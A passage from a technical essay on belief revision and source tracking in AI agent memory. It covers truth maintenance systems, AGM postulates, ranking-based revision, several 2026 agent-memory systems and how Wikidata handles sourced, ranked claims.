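De Kleer nevertheless considered his system practical with 1,000 assumptions. The labels hold only the smallest environments, and one small nogood rules out every set that contains it, so the program never has to process most of the possible sets. He argued that only a carefully contrived problem would force it to go through all 2^n.

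Labels can still grow long in ordinary cases. If a decision needs ten facts and each fact has two independent sources, there are only 20 assumptions, but the decision's label has 2^10, or 1,024, environments. De Kleer also warns that his design suits tasks that call for all the solutions, and that finding just one takes extra work. An agent handling a request from Alice usually needs one answer, so it may be more efficient to store only the justifications and trace them back when a decision is important enough.

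### What the links leave out

The label {D}, {P} records that either Dana or the personnel office is enough to support the belief, but not that the personnel office is much more likely to be right. The nogood {D, I} records that Dana and the invoice cannot both be right, but gives no reason to prefer either. Doyle's method of choosing a culprit also lacks information about which source is more reliable.

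Neither system can represent hedges. Once the problem solver has written J1, Dana's "I think" supports the conclusion as fully as a signed letter would. Reductionists about testimony require the premise "Dana is reliable on roles", which has to come from outside the system.

Justifications let an agent find the beliefs that depend on Dana, but they don't determine how much to trust her. Finding those beliefs is still a large part of what the agent needs on 20 May. The remaining difficulty is practical, because Doyle's problem solver drew each conclusion itself and could record its reasons as it went, whereas an agent's memory usually contains only text.

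### Leaving the retraction to a language model

The simplest alternative is to store no links. The agent would put Dana's remark, her correction and the personnel email in the prompt, and the model would work out what still holds. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this ability in ten open-weight models.

In their simplest task, the model chooses between candidates A, B and C. The rule is to pick whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. B has priority, so the model picks B. The experimenters then withdraw B's priority and ask again. In half the cases B also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same, and in the other half it should change. They ran similar tests on bAbI, a set of short stories about changing situations, and on two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The table gives the percentage of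 correct answers, averaged over the ten models.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |

When the experimenters withdrew B's priority, the models often gave up B as well, although they still had the scores. The exception was bAbI, where the models did worse when the answer should have changed. In the admin case, a model that gave up a belief that still had support would read Dana's correction and conclude that Alice is not an admin, despite the email from the personnel office. Doyle's system avoids this mistake by looking for another valid justification before it marks a node OUT.

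Asking for a short explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Instructions to consider the remaining evidence helped less. In the five models that received them, they added 8.6 percentage points in the candidate task and 3.2 on average across all four tasks. Fine-tuning on a task helped a lot with that task but only modestly and unevenly with the others. The largest of the ten models has 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may well do better. But the candidate task only requires comparing three numbers, and a fixed rule would have got every case right.

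### Memories that follow links

Three systems from October and November 2026 store links between memory entries and use a rule to follow them. Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland is the first author of all three papers. The systems differ mainly in where the links come from.

In PACMI, a person supplies them. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe it, the memory is a graph in which one entry can support another or have been used by it. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which entries it directly replaces, and a rule then follows the links from those entries. Entries can be in four states:

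- Active entries are current.
- Entries that need verification depended on something that has changed.
- Historical entries serve mainly to answer questions about the past.
- Superseded entries state a value that newer evidence has replaced.

The memory deletes nothing. It ranks entries differently depending on whether the question is about the present or the past, so "Who was an admin in May?" can still retrieve Alice's entry.

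The test had 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best competing method made 29. All of that difference came from questions that took an outdated fact for granted, such as asking for a restaurant near a home the user has left. PACMI has a separate step that checks for such premises, and without it the errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. Without the step that follows links, total errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old entries and the prompt had room for five, so the model could usually see the new evidence and work out its effects unaided. The accuracy figure is therefore good evidence for checking premises and weak evidence for following links. (A competing method that rewrote old entries in place got only 42% of the questions about the past right.)

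PACMI also downgrades an entry that loses one of its supports without checking for another, as Doyle's system did. Dana's correction would therefore put "Alice is an admin" in doubt even with the personnel email on file. The benchmark contained no case of this kind.

### Links that a model writes down at the time

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study failures that undermine conclusions only indirectly connected to them. An agent publishes software packages and other items, and must verify each one unless its memory shows that it has already passed. In one example, a library passes because the model inside it passed, and the model passed because the key that signed it was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. Searching memory for the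 library named in the request doesn't bring up the revocation notice, which named only the key.

Every entry in that memory was true when the agent wrote it. Still, with a memory of separate facts, the agent published 844 (62%) of the 1,364 items whose failure was further up the chain. With Mem0, it published 42%.

Tether has the model that writes the memory add one field to each verdict, listing the exact items and versions that the verdict rests on. Before each request, a rule follows these lists through the whole store. If anything behind a verdict has failed or has a newer version on record, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and verifies the item again. The agent never sees the lists. In the main setting, the agent with Tether published 4 of the 1,364 items (0.3%) and made 37% fewer verification calls than an agent that checks everything. Marking every verdict as unsettled after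 any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more calls than Tether.

Giving the model more to read was a poor substitute. With the separate facts, the agent saw an outdated verdict together with a record about the failed item and decided without a check in 318 cases. It still published the item in 199 of them. Even when the models that wrote and read the memory could see the entire store, the agent published 25% of the items with a failure further up. This agent had to work out for itself which conclusions had lost their support, and it gave up too few. The models in the candidate task made the opposite error when they were told directly that a support had gone.

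Wang and colleagues also tried writing the unsettled status back into the memory. Unsafe publications further down the chain rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the model that wrote later entries took those statuses as input, although no session had stated them. This is a reason to recompute derived beliefs from the records and keep them separate from what sources reported.

Tether's weak point is recording dependency links. The writing model captured 99.8% of the links when the user stated the dependency in the same message that asked for the verification. When the dependency came up in an earlier session, the model captured 84%, and the agent published 9.4% of the items with a failure further up the chain. When it came up later, the model captured 66%, and the agent published 22.1% of such items. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing items whose chain was missing a link, compared with 1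 of the 370 whose chain was complete. A weaker writing model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also left many failures unrecorded, and the agent then published 30% of such items.

Software dependencies are simpler than testimony in that a library fails if any of its parts fails, so Tether never has to determine whether a second support is enough. The agent can also settle any doubt by calling a verification tool that is always right. The nearest equivalent for Alice's role is the staff directory, but many things people tell an agent can't be looked up anywhere.

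### Links that a model has to guess

People rarely state what their conclusions rest on. In an example from *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at three o'clock is feasible and the agent plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which contradicts the earlier belief that they were free, but doesn't say that the review is no longer feasible.

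Their system, StateGraph, looks for possible links between beliefs using clues such as a shared task, a shared time or the word "because". It then uses a model to check whether the second belief in each pair would still hold if the first no longer did and all the other evidence stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the link is strict. If the first belief helps but the second could stand or become merely doubtful without it, the link is weak. If the first makes no difference, StateGraph drops the link. When a belief fails, StateGraph brings back Doyle's search for another justification, withdrawing strictly dependent beliefs only if they have no other support. It flags weakly dependent ones as uncertain.

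The guesses are often wrong. On 50 test cases, StateGraph's candidate links included only 62.5% of the true links, and its final set had an F1 score of 61.7%. (F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of proposed links that are right.) It was better at identifying which later beliefs had to be dropped, with an F1 of 79.5%, against 64.3% for CUPMem, the best existing memory tested. A wrong link lowers this second F1 score only if it changes a belief's status.

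Without the step of looking for other support, the second score fell to 68.2% and the rate of needless withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. Without the question about whether the second belief would still hold, the score fell to 65.9% and the rate of needless withdrawals rose to 19.0%.

These figures are preliminary because Wang and colleagues wrote the 50 cases themselves and no longer have a record of how many times they ran each configuration. The same model also proposes the links, tests them and judges whether other support exists, so one misreading can pass all three stages. If the model treats the personnel email as independent of Dana's remark when the email only repeats what Dana told the office, it will keep a belief that has lost its only source.

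An agent can avoid some of the guessing by recording links while it still has the information. When a model turns Dana's sentence into "Alice is an admin", the sentence is in its prompt, so recording the link takes almost no effort. The access decision of 10 June is harder to link, because the program knows which entries it pasted into the prompt but not which ones the model relied on. It could link the decision to all of them. The experiments with Tether suggest that extra links are safer than missing ones when checking takes little effort. When Wang and colleagues deleted 20% of the links, the agent published 21.2% of the items that had a failure upstream. When they added about the same number of false links, safety hardly changed, and checks per unaffected item rose from 0.15 to 0.30.

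## Belief revision theory: changing a set of accepted sentences

A truth maintenance system can withdraw a belief because it has stored the reasons for it. Belief revision theory works with only a set of sentences that an agent accepts and a new sentence that may conflict with them. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. They laid down postulates, which are conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, rather than writing a program. A memory of bare belief entries closely resembles their sets of sentences, since it also holds accepted claims without recording who made them.

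### Adding, removing and revising

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) presents the AGM model, in which an agent's beliefs form a set K that contains everything that follows from it. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set A. No real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what the agent is committed to believing.

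Three operations change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The agent first gives up "not p" and then adds p.

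Contraction usually involves a choice. Suppose K contains "Alice is an admin" and "admins may open the customer database", and the agent then learns that Alice may not open it. The agent must give up one of the two sentences, and logic doesn't determine which. In an AGM contraction, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them and keeps what they have in common. Gärdenfors proposed defining "best" by entrenchment, an ordering of sentences by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the agent would probably keep the access rule and give up Alice's role. The ordering need not reflect who supplied either sentence.

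The six basic postulates for revision are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing beyond p and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If nothing in K contradicts p, the agent simply adds it. |
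| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates together require that if q is compatible with K ∗ p, revising K by "p and q" gives the same result as revising K by p and then adding q.

### Recovery, and a novel about Cleopatra

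Contraction has its own postulates, and the most disputed is Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

An agent that gives up p and then accepts it again must get back all its old beliefs. This seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again.

One of the encyclopedia's counterexamples to Recovery is about testimony. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for either was the novel.

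This happens because K is closed, so if it contains "Cleopatra had a daughter", it also contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a daughter". In classical logic, such a conditional is true whenever its second half is. The conditional doesn't imply that Cleopatra had any children, so it survives the contraction. When the reader again accepts that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a daughter. Nothing in K shows that the conditional also came from the novel. With testimony records, the reader could have found and dropped everything that depended on the novel.

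Recovery is hard to remove from the theory while K stays closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists constructing a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem.

### Two memories with the same consequences

Recovery can fail when the theory starts from a belief base, a finite list of the sentences an agent explicitly holds. Sven Ove Hansson developed much of this version, which is closer to a database. Consider two memories:

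- Memory A has two entries, "Alice is an admin" and "Alice works in Leeds".
- Memory B has one entry, "Alice is an admin and works in Leeds".

Memories A and B have the same consequences, so AGM treats them as the same belief set. If the agent gives up "Alice is an admin", Memory A keeps the entry about Leeds, but Memory B loses its only entry. If the agent later accepts again that Alice is an admin, Memory B still doesn't contain her city.

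Which result is better depends on where the claims came from. If Dana made both claims in one message about the wrong Alice, the agent should lose both. If the claim about the city came from the staff directory, the agent should keep it. A belief base can capture this difference if each entry corresponds to one source. But an extraction step that merges fragments into complete facts groups them by subject, so it may combine Dana's guess with the directory's listing.

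### Whether to keep the reasons

AGM and truth maintenance systems are on opposite sides of the dispute between coherence and foundations theories. In 1990 Gärdenfors defended the coherence side. Like Harman, he pointed to evidence that people go on believing things after learning that the original evidence was bad, and to the burden of recording every justification. He also argued that an entrenchment ordering can partly take the place of reasons, because it shows which beliefs the agent would lose if it gave up others.

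Doyle replied in 1992 that the two approaches had more in common than this suggested, and that the coherence theory did not clearly require less computation. A truth maintenance system is also designed to preserve beliefs, and AGM needs a logically closed set and an ordering of its sentences. Later results support his point about computation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method can do it quickly for every large set of beliefs.

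After Dana's correction of 20 May, the agent should contract K by "Alice is an admin" only if the claim has no other support, but K contains no information about what supports the claim.

### Success and the latest speaker

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, argue that whether Success holds depends on the status of the input. It holds almost by definition if the agent revises by p only after accepting p, and it also holds if the agent's observations are always true. It doesn't hold for everything that an agent merely seems to observe. A scientist convinced that heavy objects fall faster may drop two books from the tower of Pisa, see them land together, and still keep her theory after one trial.

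Testimony is even further from accepted fact. Suppose Alice tells the agent on 10 June that she is an admin. If the agent revises by her claim, the Success postulate requires it to believe her, regardless of what the directory listed that morning. If Mira then denies it and the agent revises again, it has to believe Mira. *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, 1998) criticizes this bias toward the latest input, which makes an agent ignore even the fact that it has observed p twice as often as "not p". A memory that overwrites an old entry whenever someone makes a new claim has the same bias.

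### Revising by "Dana said so"

The obvious repair is to change the input. For unreliable sensors, Friedman and Halpern suggest revising by "the sensor gave a high reading" instead of "the temperature is high". Similarly, the agent can revise by "on 3 May Dana said that Alice was an admin". Success is then harmless, provided the memory recorded Dana's remark correctly.

The repair also prevents most conflicts. "Dana said that Alice was an admin" and "Mira said that Alice wasn't" can both be true, so by Vacuity the agent adds the second report and removes nothing. A store of reports therefore normally needs only expansion.

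But the agent still has to decide whether Alice is an admin. Suppose it accepts two conditionals, "if Dana said so, Alice is an admin" and "if Mira denied it, Alice is not". Once both have spoken, the reports and the conditionals together are inconsistent, and the agent must give something up. The postulates allow it to give up the belief that Dana spoke. A designer can prevent this by ranking all reports above all conditionals. The agent then has to drop one of the conditionals, and its choice should depend on whether Dana or Mira is more reliable.

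The difficulty is now in deciding whether what someone said is true, and AGM requires the designer to have settled this already by supplying the ordering. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users or data. Still, the repair separates whether Dana said it, which the agent can usually check, from whether she was right.

### Computing beliefs from a list of reports

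Boutilier and colleagues give a rule for that step. In their model, the agent's state is the full list of what it has observed, and its beliefs are a function of that list. The agent starts with a ranking of possible histories, each of which combines a state of the world with a sequence of observations. Rank 0 is the most plausible, and higher ranks are more surprising. When a report arrives, the agent rules out the histories in which it would not have received that report, then believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible histories that remain.

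In one example, a survey repeatedly asks a man about his salary. The agent initially thinks he earns $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. It also thinks he probably exaggerates, either by $20,000 every time or by $10,000, then $20,000, then $30,000. He first reports $60,000, so the agent believes he earns $40,000 or $50,000. His second answer is $70,000, which fits only the growing exaggeration, so the agent concludes he earns $50,000, a figure he never gave. A memory that kept only his latest answer would hold $70,000, which is less accurate than his first answer.

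The calculation is simpler if each report depends only on the facts and not on earlier reports. The agent then needs just a rank for each possible state w, written κ(w), and a rank for how surprising the report would be in that state:

new κ(w) = κ(w) + κ(report | w) − m,

where m is the smallest of the sums, so that the most plausible state again has rank 0. This is a rough counterpart of Bayesian updating, with whole numbers in place of probabilities.

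Suppose most employees are not admins, so the agent gives "Alice is an admin" rank 2 and "Alice is not an admin" rank 0. A colleague's report that she is an admin has rank 0 if it is true and rank 1 if it is false.

| Reports received | Admin | Not an admin | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | She is not an admin |
| One | 1 | 0 | She is not an admin |
| Two | 0 | 0 | Neither |
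| Three | 0 | 1 | She is an admin |

Dana's report alone doesn't convince the agent, so the Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept each new piece of information, doesn't hold. The report still makes the agent readier to believe the next one. The order of the reports doesn't matter. Boutilier and colleagues prove that Success holds if the agent can rule out false observations altogether.

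This simplification weakens the case for keeping records, because the agent can update the ranks and discard the reports. But it works only while the assumptions behind the ranks are right. If the second colleague was repeating what Dana had told him, the agent has counted one mistake twice. If Dana later turns out to be careless, the agent should lower the weight of her report, but the ranks don't show which part came from her.

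Repeated reports of a claim can also be evidence against it. In another version of the survey, people who earn $100,000 seldom answer, while some who earn $90,000 claim to earn $100,000. Each claim of $100,000 then makes $90,000 more likely, even though people who earn $90,000 tell the truth more often than they exaggerate. To interpret a report, the agent needs to know how often speakers are right and who would make the report if it were false.

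### Merging by reliability instead of recency

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, also keep the inputs but sort them into levels of reliability. In their example, someone comes home to three phone messages from friends about a party she missed. She can't learn anything about what happened there from the order of the messages. For a historical event, an older report may even be better than a recent one, because its author was closer to the event.

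The agent starts with the most reliable level and works down. If there is only one report at each level, it accepts each report consistent with those it has already accepted and skips the others. If several reports share a level, it needs a rule for conflicts among them. Suppose Dana and a colleague, Carl, report that Alice was an admin on 3 May, and Mira, whom the agent considers equally reliable, denies it. Under one rule, discrimin, the agent considers every consistent group of reports to which it cannot add another without contradiction. Dana and Carl's reports form one such group and Mira's forms the other, so the agent suspends judgment. Under another rule, leximin, the agent prefers the largest group and accepts that Alice was an admin. Counting reports makes sense only if Carl didn't get his information from Dana.

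If the staff directory is on a higher level and shows that Alice wasn't an admin, both rules follow it, however many colleagues disagree. This keeps many weak sources from overriding a strong one, but it also means weak evidence can no longer add up as it did with the ranks. For example, ten colleagues who saw Alice use admin rights might reasonably outweigh one directory listing.

Delgrande and colleagues show that AGM revision is a special case of this method in which the only items are the old beliefs and a more reliable new sentence. Success therefore assumes that the new sentence is more reliable, and a designer can adopt that assumption when the source is the staff directory and reject it when the source is Alice.

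The argument against recency assumes that the facts stay the same. Alice's role can change, so a report from June may rightly replace one from May even if both were true when made. One solution is to date the claim, as in "Alice was an admin on 3 May". A record then needs both the date of the remark and the date it describes. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) covers worlds that change as agents act in them, and its method discards the least reliable observations when they cannot all be right.

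### Trusting a speaker on some subjects

A single reliability level for Dana is too simple if she knows about promotions but not about computer security. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, represents a report as a speaker paired with a sentence, and trusts the speaker only on distinctions the speaker can make. In his example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the diamond in her necklace is fake. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the necklace.

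To do this, the agent groups possible states into cells, putting two states in the same cell if it doesn't trust the speaker to tell them apart. Suppose Dana says, "Alice is an admin and the customer database is encrypted," and the agent trusts her to know whether Alice is an admin but not whether the database is encrypted. The agent finds every cell that contains a state in which Dana's whole sentence is true, and takes her report as evidence that the actual state is in one of those cells. Here there is only one such cell, and it contains every state in which Alice is an admin, whether or not the database is encrypted. The agent therefore learns only that Alice is an admin, and it revises its beliefs with that information using ordinary AGM revision. If it trusts Dana on nothing, its beliefs don't change, and if it trusts her on everything, the method reduces to AGM revision.

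If the agent trusts two speakers on the same subject and they contradict each other, no state fits both reports. For these cases Hunter replaces the cells with distances between states, which can represent degrees of trust. He later developed the approach with Richard Booth. The trust has to come from outside the model, and the cells represent expertise, not honesty. Alice presumably knows her own role better than anyone, so an agent that considered only expertise would believe her on 10 June.

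The agent also has to keep the original report if its trust in the source may change. If it stored only "Alice is an admin" from Dana's report and later learned that Dana manages database security, it could not recover what she had said about encryption.

### Kumiho: AGM postulates for an agent's memory

Kumiho is a commercial agent memory whose designer claims it satisfies AGM postulates. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes it as a graph of items, such as "Alice's role". Each item has a series of revisions whose text never changes, and a movable tag marks the current one. To revise a belief, the program writes a new revision, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the tag. To contract, it removes the tag or marks the item as deprecated. The agent's normal search returns only tagged revisions of active items, but an auditor can read everything, including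 links to the evidence.

The formal beliefs are the contents of all tagged revisions, which form a belief base. Park claims to have proved versions of Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality for this base. He also claims that contraction satisfies two of Hansson's postulates, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which allow it to remove a sentence only if that sentence helped to imply the one the agent is giving up.

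The proofs concern a very simple logic. Each stored belief is a triple of an item, a field and a value, such as (Alice's role, summary, "admin"), and no triple implies or contradicts another. Park chose this weak logic partly because earlier work had shown that the richer description logics used for many knowledge bases cannot satisfy the AGM postulates. But in such a weak logic, Consistency rules out almost nothing. If one item has the summary "Alice is an admin" and another has "Alice is not an admin", the logic treats them as unrelated strings, and the memory counts as consistent.

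Vacuity fails in Park's own worked example. A user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones, and Kumiho replaces the old preference. In the logic, the two preferences don't contradict each other, so Vacuity requires the memory to keep both. Replacing the old one is sensible, but justifying it would require a rule that a user has only one current preference per topic. Park acknowledges that the logic cannot express such a rule.

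The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment have a gap too. Suppose one revision contains both "Alice is an admin" and "Alice works in Leeds". When the agent gives up the first claim, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole revision, which also removes the second claim. Park concedes that the second claim doesn't help to imply the first, but argues that storing them together connects them closely enough. The postulates require more than shared storage. They would hold if each item contained a single belief, which Kumiho allows but doesn't require. All 49 scenarios in a test suite passed without exposing either problem.

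Park's rejection of Recovery is better founded. If the agent gives up the claim about Alice's role and later accepts it again, Kumiho writes a new revision with only that claim. It doesn't bring back the old revision's other contents, which may have had the same faulty source. The old revision is still in the graph, so someone can restore it by moving the tag to it, and the history records the move.

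The proofs also cover only what happens after a language model has turned conversation into triples and chosen which item to revise. If the model files Dana's remark and the directory's listing under different items, neither replaces the other. If it files Alice's claim of 10 June under "Alice's role", then under Success the tag moves to her claim, even if the previous revision came from the directory. The link to the directory's evidence remains, but the revision rule doesn't use it.

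Park leaves the two supplementary postulates open because proving them would require an entrenchment ordering or something equivalent. He suggests that the ordering might rank preferences by recency, facts by their supporting sources, and inferences by a confidence score.

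## Wikidata: a public database of sourced claims

Wikidata is a free database that anyone can edit. It opened in October 2012 to supply Wikipedia with structured data, such as dates, populations and family ties. By early 2025 it held 1.65 billion statements, according to Wikipedia. Like Kumiho, it keeps rival versions of a claim and marks the current one. Volunteers and their programs have run it in public for 14 years, so there is evidence of how this design works in practice.

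### Why Wikidata records what sources say

Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014) report in *Wikidata* that Wikipedia gave three different populations for Rome: one in its English article on the city, one in the Italian article and one in an English article on Italian cities. If a database had room for only one number, somebody would have to decide which was right. Vrandečić and Krötzsch argue that there is no "true population of Rome", only a population as published by a particular source, such as the city in 2011. Wikidata's *Help:Statements* likewise says that the database gives Germany's population only according to a source, such as *The World Factbook*.

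In an essay on the Wikimedia Deutschland blog, Vrandečić adds that people expect a database to return the one correct answer. Editors can carefully explain in an encyclopedia article who recognizes Kosovo as a state, but they can't fit that explanation into a database field. Wikidata therefore accepts contradictory statements and lets readers decide which sources to trust. Editors can include a statement if people can verify that a source makes it, whether or not it is true.

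On this account, every Wikidata statement is a testimony record, but its structure is closer to a claim with a source tag. The claim is the main part, and editors can leave out the source.

### The parts of a statement

Vrandečić and Krötzsch use an estimate of Rome's population to show what a statement contains:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Item and property | Rome, population |
| Value | 2,761,477 |
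| Qualifiers | As of 2010; method: estimation |
| Reference | Istat, the Italian statistics office |
| Rank | Normal, unless an editor changes it |

The qualifiers describe the claim rather than the city. If the city publishes a different figure for 2011, an editor adds a second statement and leaves this one unchanged. Wikidata doesn't record the reference automatically, so somebody has to enter it. An agent's memory has an advantage here, because the program that receives Dana's message already has her name and the date.

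Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* defines three ranks. Editors give the preferred rank to the most current statement or the one that best represents a consensus. The normal rank is the default and implies no judgment. The deprecated rank is for errors and for views that were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. A value that used to be correct keeps its normal rank and gets an end date, so a new census doesn't turn Rome's 2010 population into an error.

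In *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues (2024) give the example of the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, which has two Wikidata statements about who painted it. The one naming Raphael has the normal rank, and the one naming Gianfrancesco Penni has the preferred rank. Albrecht Dürer's print *The Lamentation* has a deprecated statement dating it to 1504.

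The main practical reason Wikidata keeps a wrong date is so that other editors know not to add it again. An agent could keep withdrawn remarks for the same reason. If it deleted Dana's remark after her correction of 20 May and Carl repeated the remark in June, nothing in memory would show that she had withdrawn it. Wikidata has a standard reason for deprecation that fits her mistake, the conflation of two persons.

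### Plain facts computed from ranks

Di Pasquale and colleagues point out that storing a statement in Wikidata does not assert its claim. To assert it, the software adds a separate triple, which consists of an item, a property and a value, as in "*Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, creator, Penni". Wikidata's developers call these triples "truthy". A fixed rule determines which ones exist:

| Statements on record for a property | Truthy triples |
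|---|---|
| At least one preferred | All the preferred values |
| None preferred, at least one normal | All the normal values |
| Only deprecated | None |

According to Wikimedia's *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder* documentation, the truthy triples leave out ranks, qualifiers and references to make querying easier. Wikidata therefore has a layer of belief entries computed from a layer of sourced claims. This resembles the report and derived belief that an agent could store about Alice, except that a truthy triple has no link back to its statement. To find the source, a program has to look up the item and property again in the layer of sourced claims.

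Simple queries normally use the plain layer. The shortest query for Canada's population on Wikidata's query service returns only the best-ranked value, and users need a longer query to see its date and rank. The templates that fill in Wikipedia's information boxes also use the best-ranked values by default. People can therefore use Wikidata regularly without seeing a reference.

The rule depends only on ranks, so it can turn a hedged claim into an unhedged one. Wikidata lists Giacomo Balla's painting *Abstract Speed + Sound* as part of a triptych, with the qualifier "possibly". The statement has normal rank and no preferred rival, so it also appears as a truthy triple, without the qualifier. Dana's "I think" would disappear in the same way, although Wikidata's full statement still contains the hedge.

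### How good the references are

In February 2014, 65% of Wikidata's 30 million statements had a source. *RQSS* (2024), which introduces a scoring system for Wikidata's references, puts the share at more than 73%. A simple count can include references that only record that somebody imported the value from a Wikipedia edition. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how much Wikidata contains about an item, excludes those because they violate Wikidata's referencing policy. Some statements also don't need a citation. *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, an entry in Phabricator, the Wikimedia developers' public task tracker, describes a new measure that covers only properties that require a citation, with data starting in May 2026.

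A reference may also fail to support its claim. *RQSS* cites a 2017 study by Piscopo and colleagues, who had online workers judge references for fewer than 300 statements and then used machine learning to classify all the English-language external sources. About 70% were relevant to the statement and 80% were authoritative, so between about 50% and 70% were both. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) extended the work to other languages and added ease of access as a criterion. It counts a source as authoritative if it is unlikely to mislead people intentionally, so an honest but careless source like Dana could qualify.

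*RQSS* measured the quality of references, including whether their links still work, in Wikidata statements about genes, music and ships and in four random samples. Availability, the share of external links that open, was high in all of them, but scores for completeness and verifiability were lower. The average quality score was 0.58 out of 1. That score combines measures as different as whether a link opens and whether the site uses an encrypted connection, so it isn't the percentage of references that are good.

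For an agent, the 70% figure matters most. A claim's listed source may not support it, and a program that only checks whether the source field is empty or the link works won't detect that.

### Who sets the ranks

The plain layer updates automatically when a rank changes, but editors or their bots have to change the rank, and they are supposed to follow the consensus instead of their own opinion. Editors argue about disputed values in ordinary prose on a separate discussion page. If Istat withdrew its estimate for Rome, the references would help editors find every statement that relied on it, but they or their bots would still have to deprecate those statements. A truth maintenance system would withdraw them automatically, provided it had stored Istat's reliability as a premise.

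If nobody sets a rank, all the values stay normal and a simple query returns all of them. For a city's population, that means a list of numbers without years. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* describes unset ranks as the most likely reason a property violates the rule that it should have one best value. An outdated preferred rank is harder to notice. If an editor marked a school's student count for 2012 as preferred and someone later added the 2025 count with the normal rank, the plain layer would still return the 2012 figure. That favors the older claim, whereas belief revision is biased toward the latest speaker.

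One editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users don't notice ranks. They delete wrong statements instead of deprecating them, remove statements that others have deprecated, and ask why Wikipedia shows the wrong value.

Editors also seem to record few disagreements. Di Pasquale and colleagues found attribution debates for 0.4% of the visual artworks in Wikidata, compared with 8.5% in the image collection of the RKD, a catalogue of Dutch art. Some of the gap reflects the RKD's purpose, since it collects rejected attributions. But in a random sample of about 1.2 million Wikidata items, editors had also given a reason for the rank of only 1.2% of deprecated statements and less than 1% of preferred ones. Without a reason, the normal rank on the Raphael attribution could mean that experts rejected the attribution, that it was once correct, or that editors simply preferred another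 value.

The vocabulary for doubt is just as inconsistent. One of the two main qualifiers for expressing doubt had 419 different values in the data, and the suggested terms include both "allegation" and "allegedly". An agent that let a language model invent a label for each hedge would probably end up with a similar list. The agent could instead store Dana's own words and add a label from a short fixed list for searching.

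People who disagree with Wikidata's ranks can apply their own rule to the sourced claims. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses Wikidata to write factual questions for language models, resolved conflicts by taking the value with the most references and dropped the questions this didn't settle. A later check of the harder questions against Wikipedia and primary sources led to four corrections, one of which changed the founding year of Makran Medical College from 2015 to 2017. Counting references has the same weakness as counting colleagues' reports about Alice, but an agent that stored only the chosen value couldn't try a better rule.

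### Reports of other people's reports

Suppose Carl tells the agent, "Dana said that Alice is an admin." Carl could be wrong about what Dana said, and Dana could be wrong about Alice. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, show that either error can occur without the other. Archbishop Ussher dated the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, so attributing that date to him is correct, although the date is false. It would be wrong to say that Giorgio Vasari credited Picasso with painting *Guernica*, because Vasari died in 1574, although Picasso did paint it.

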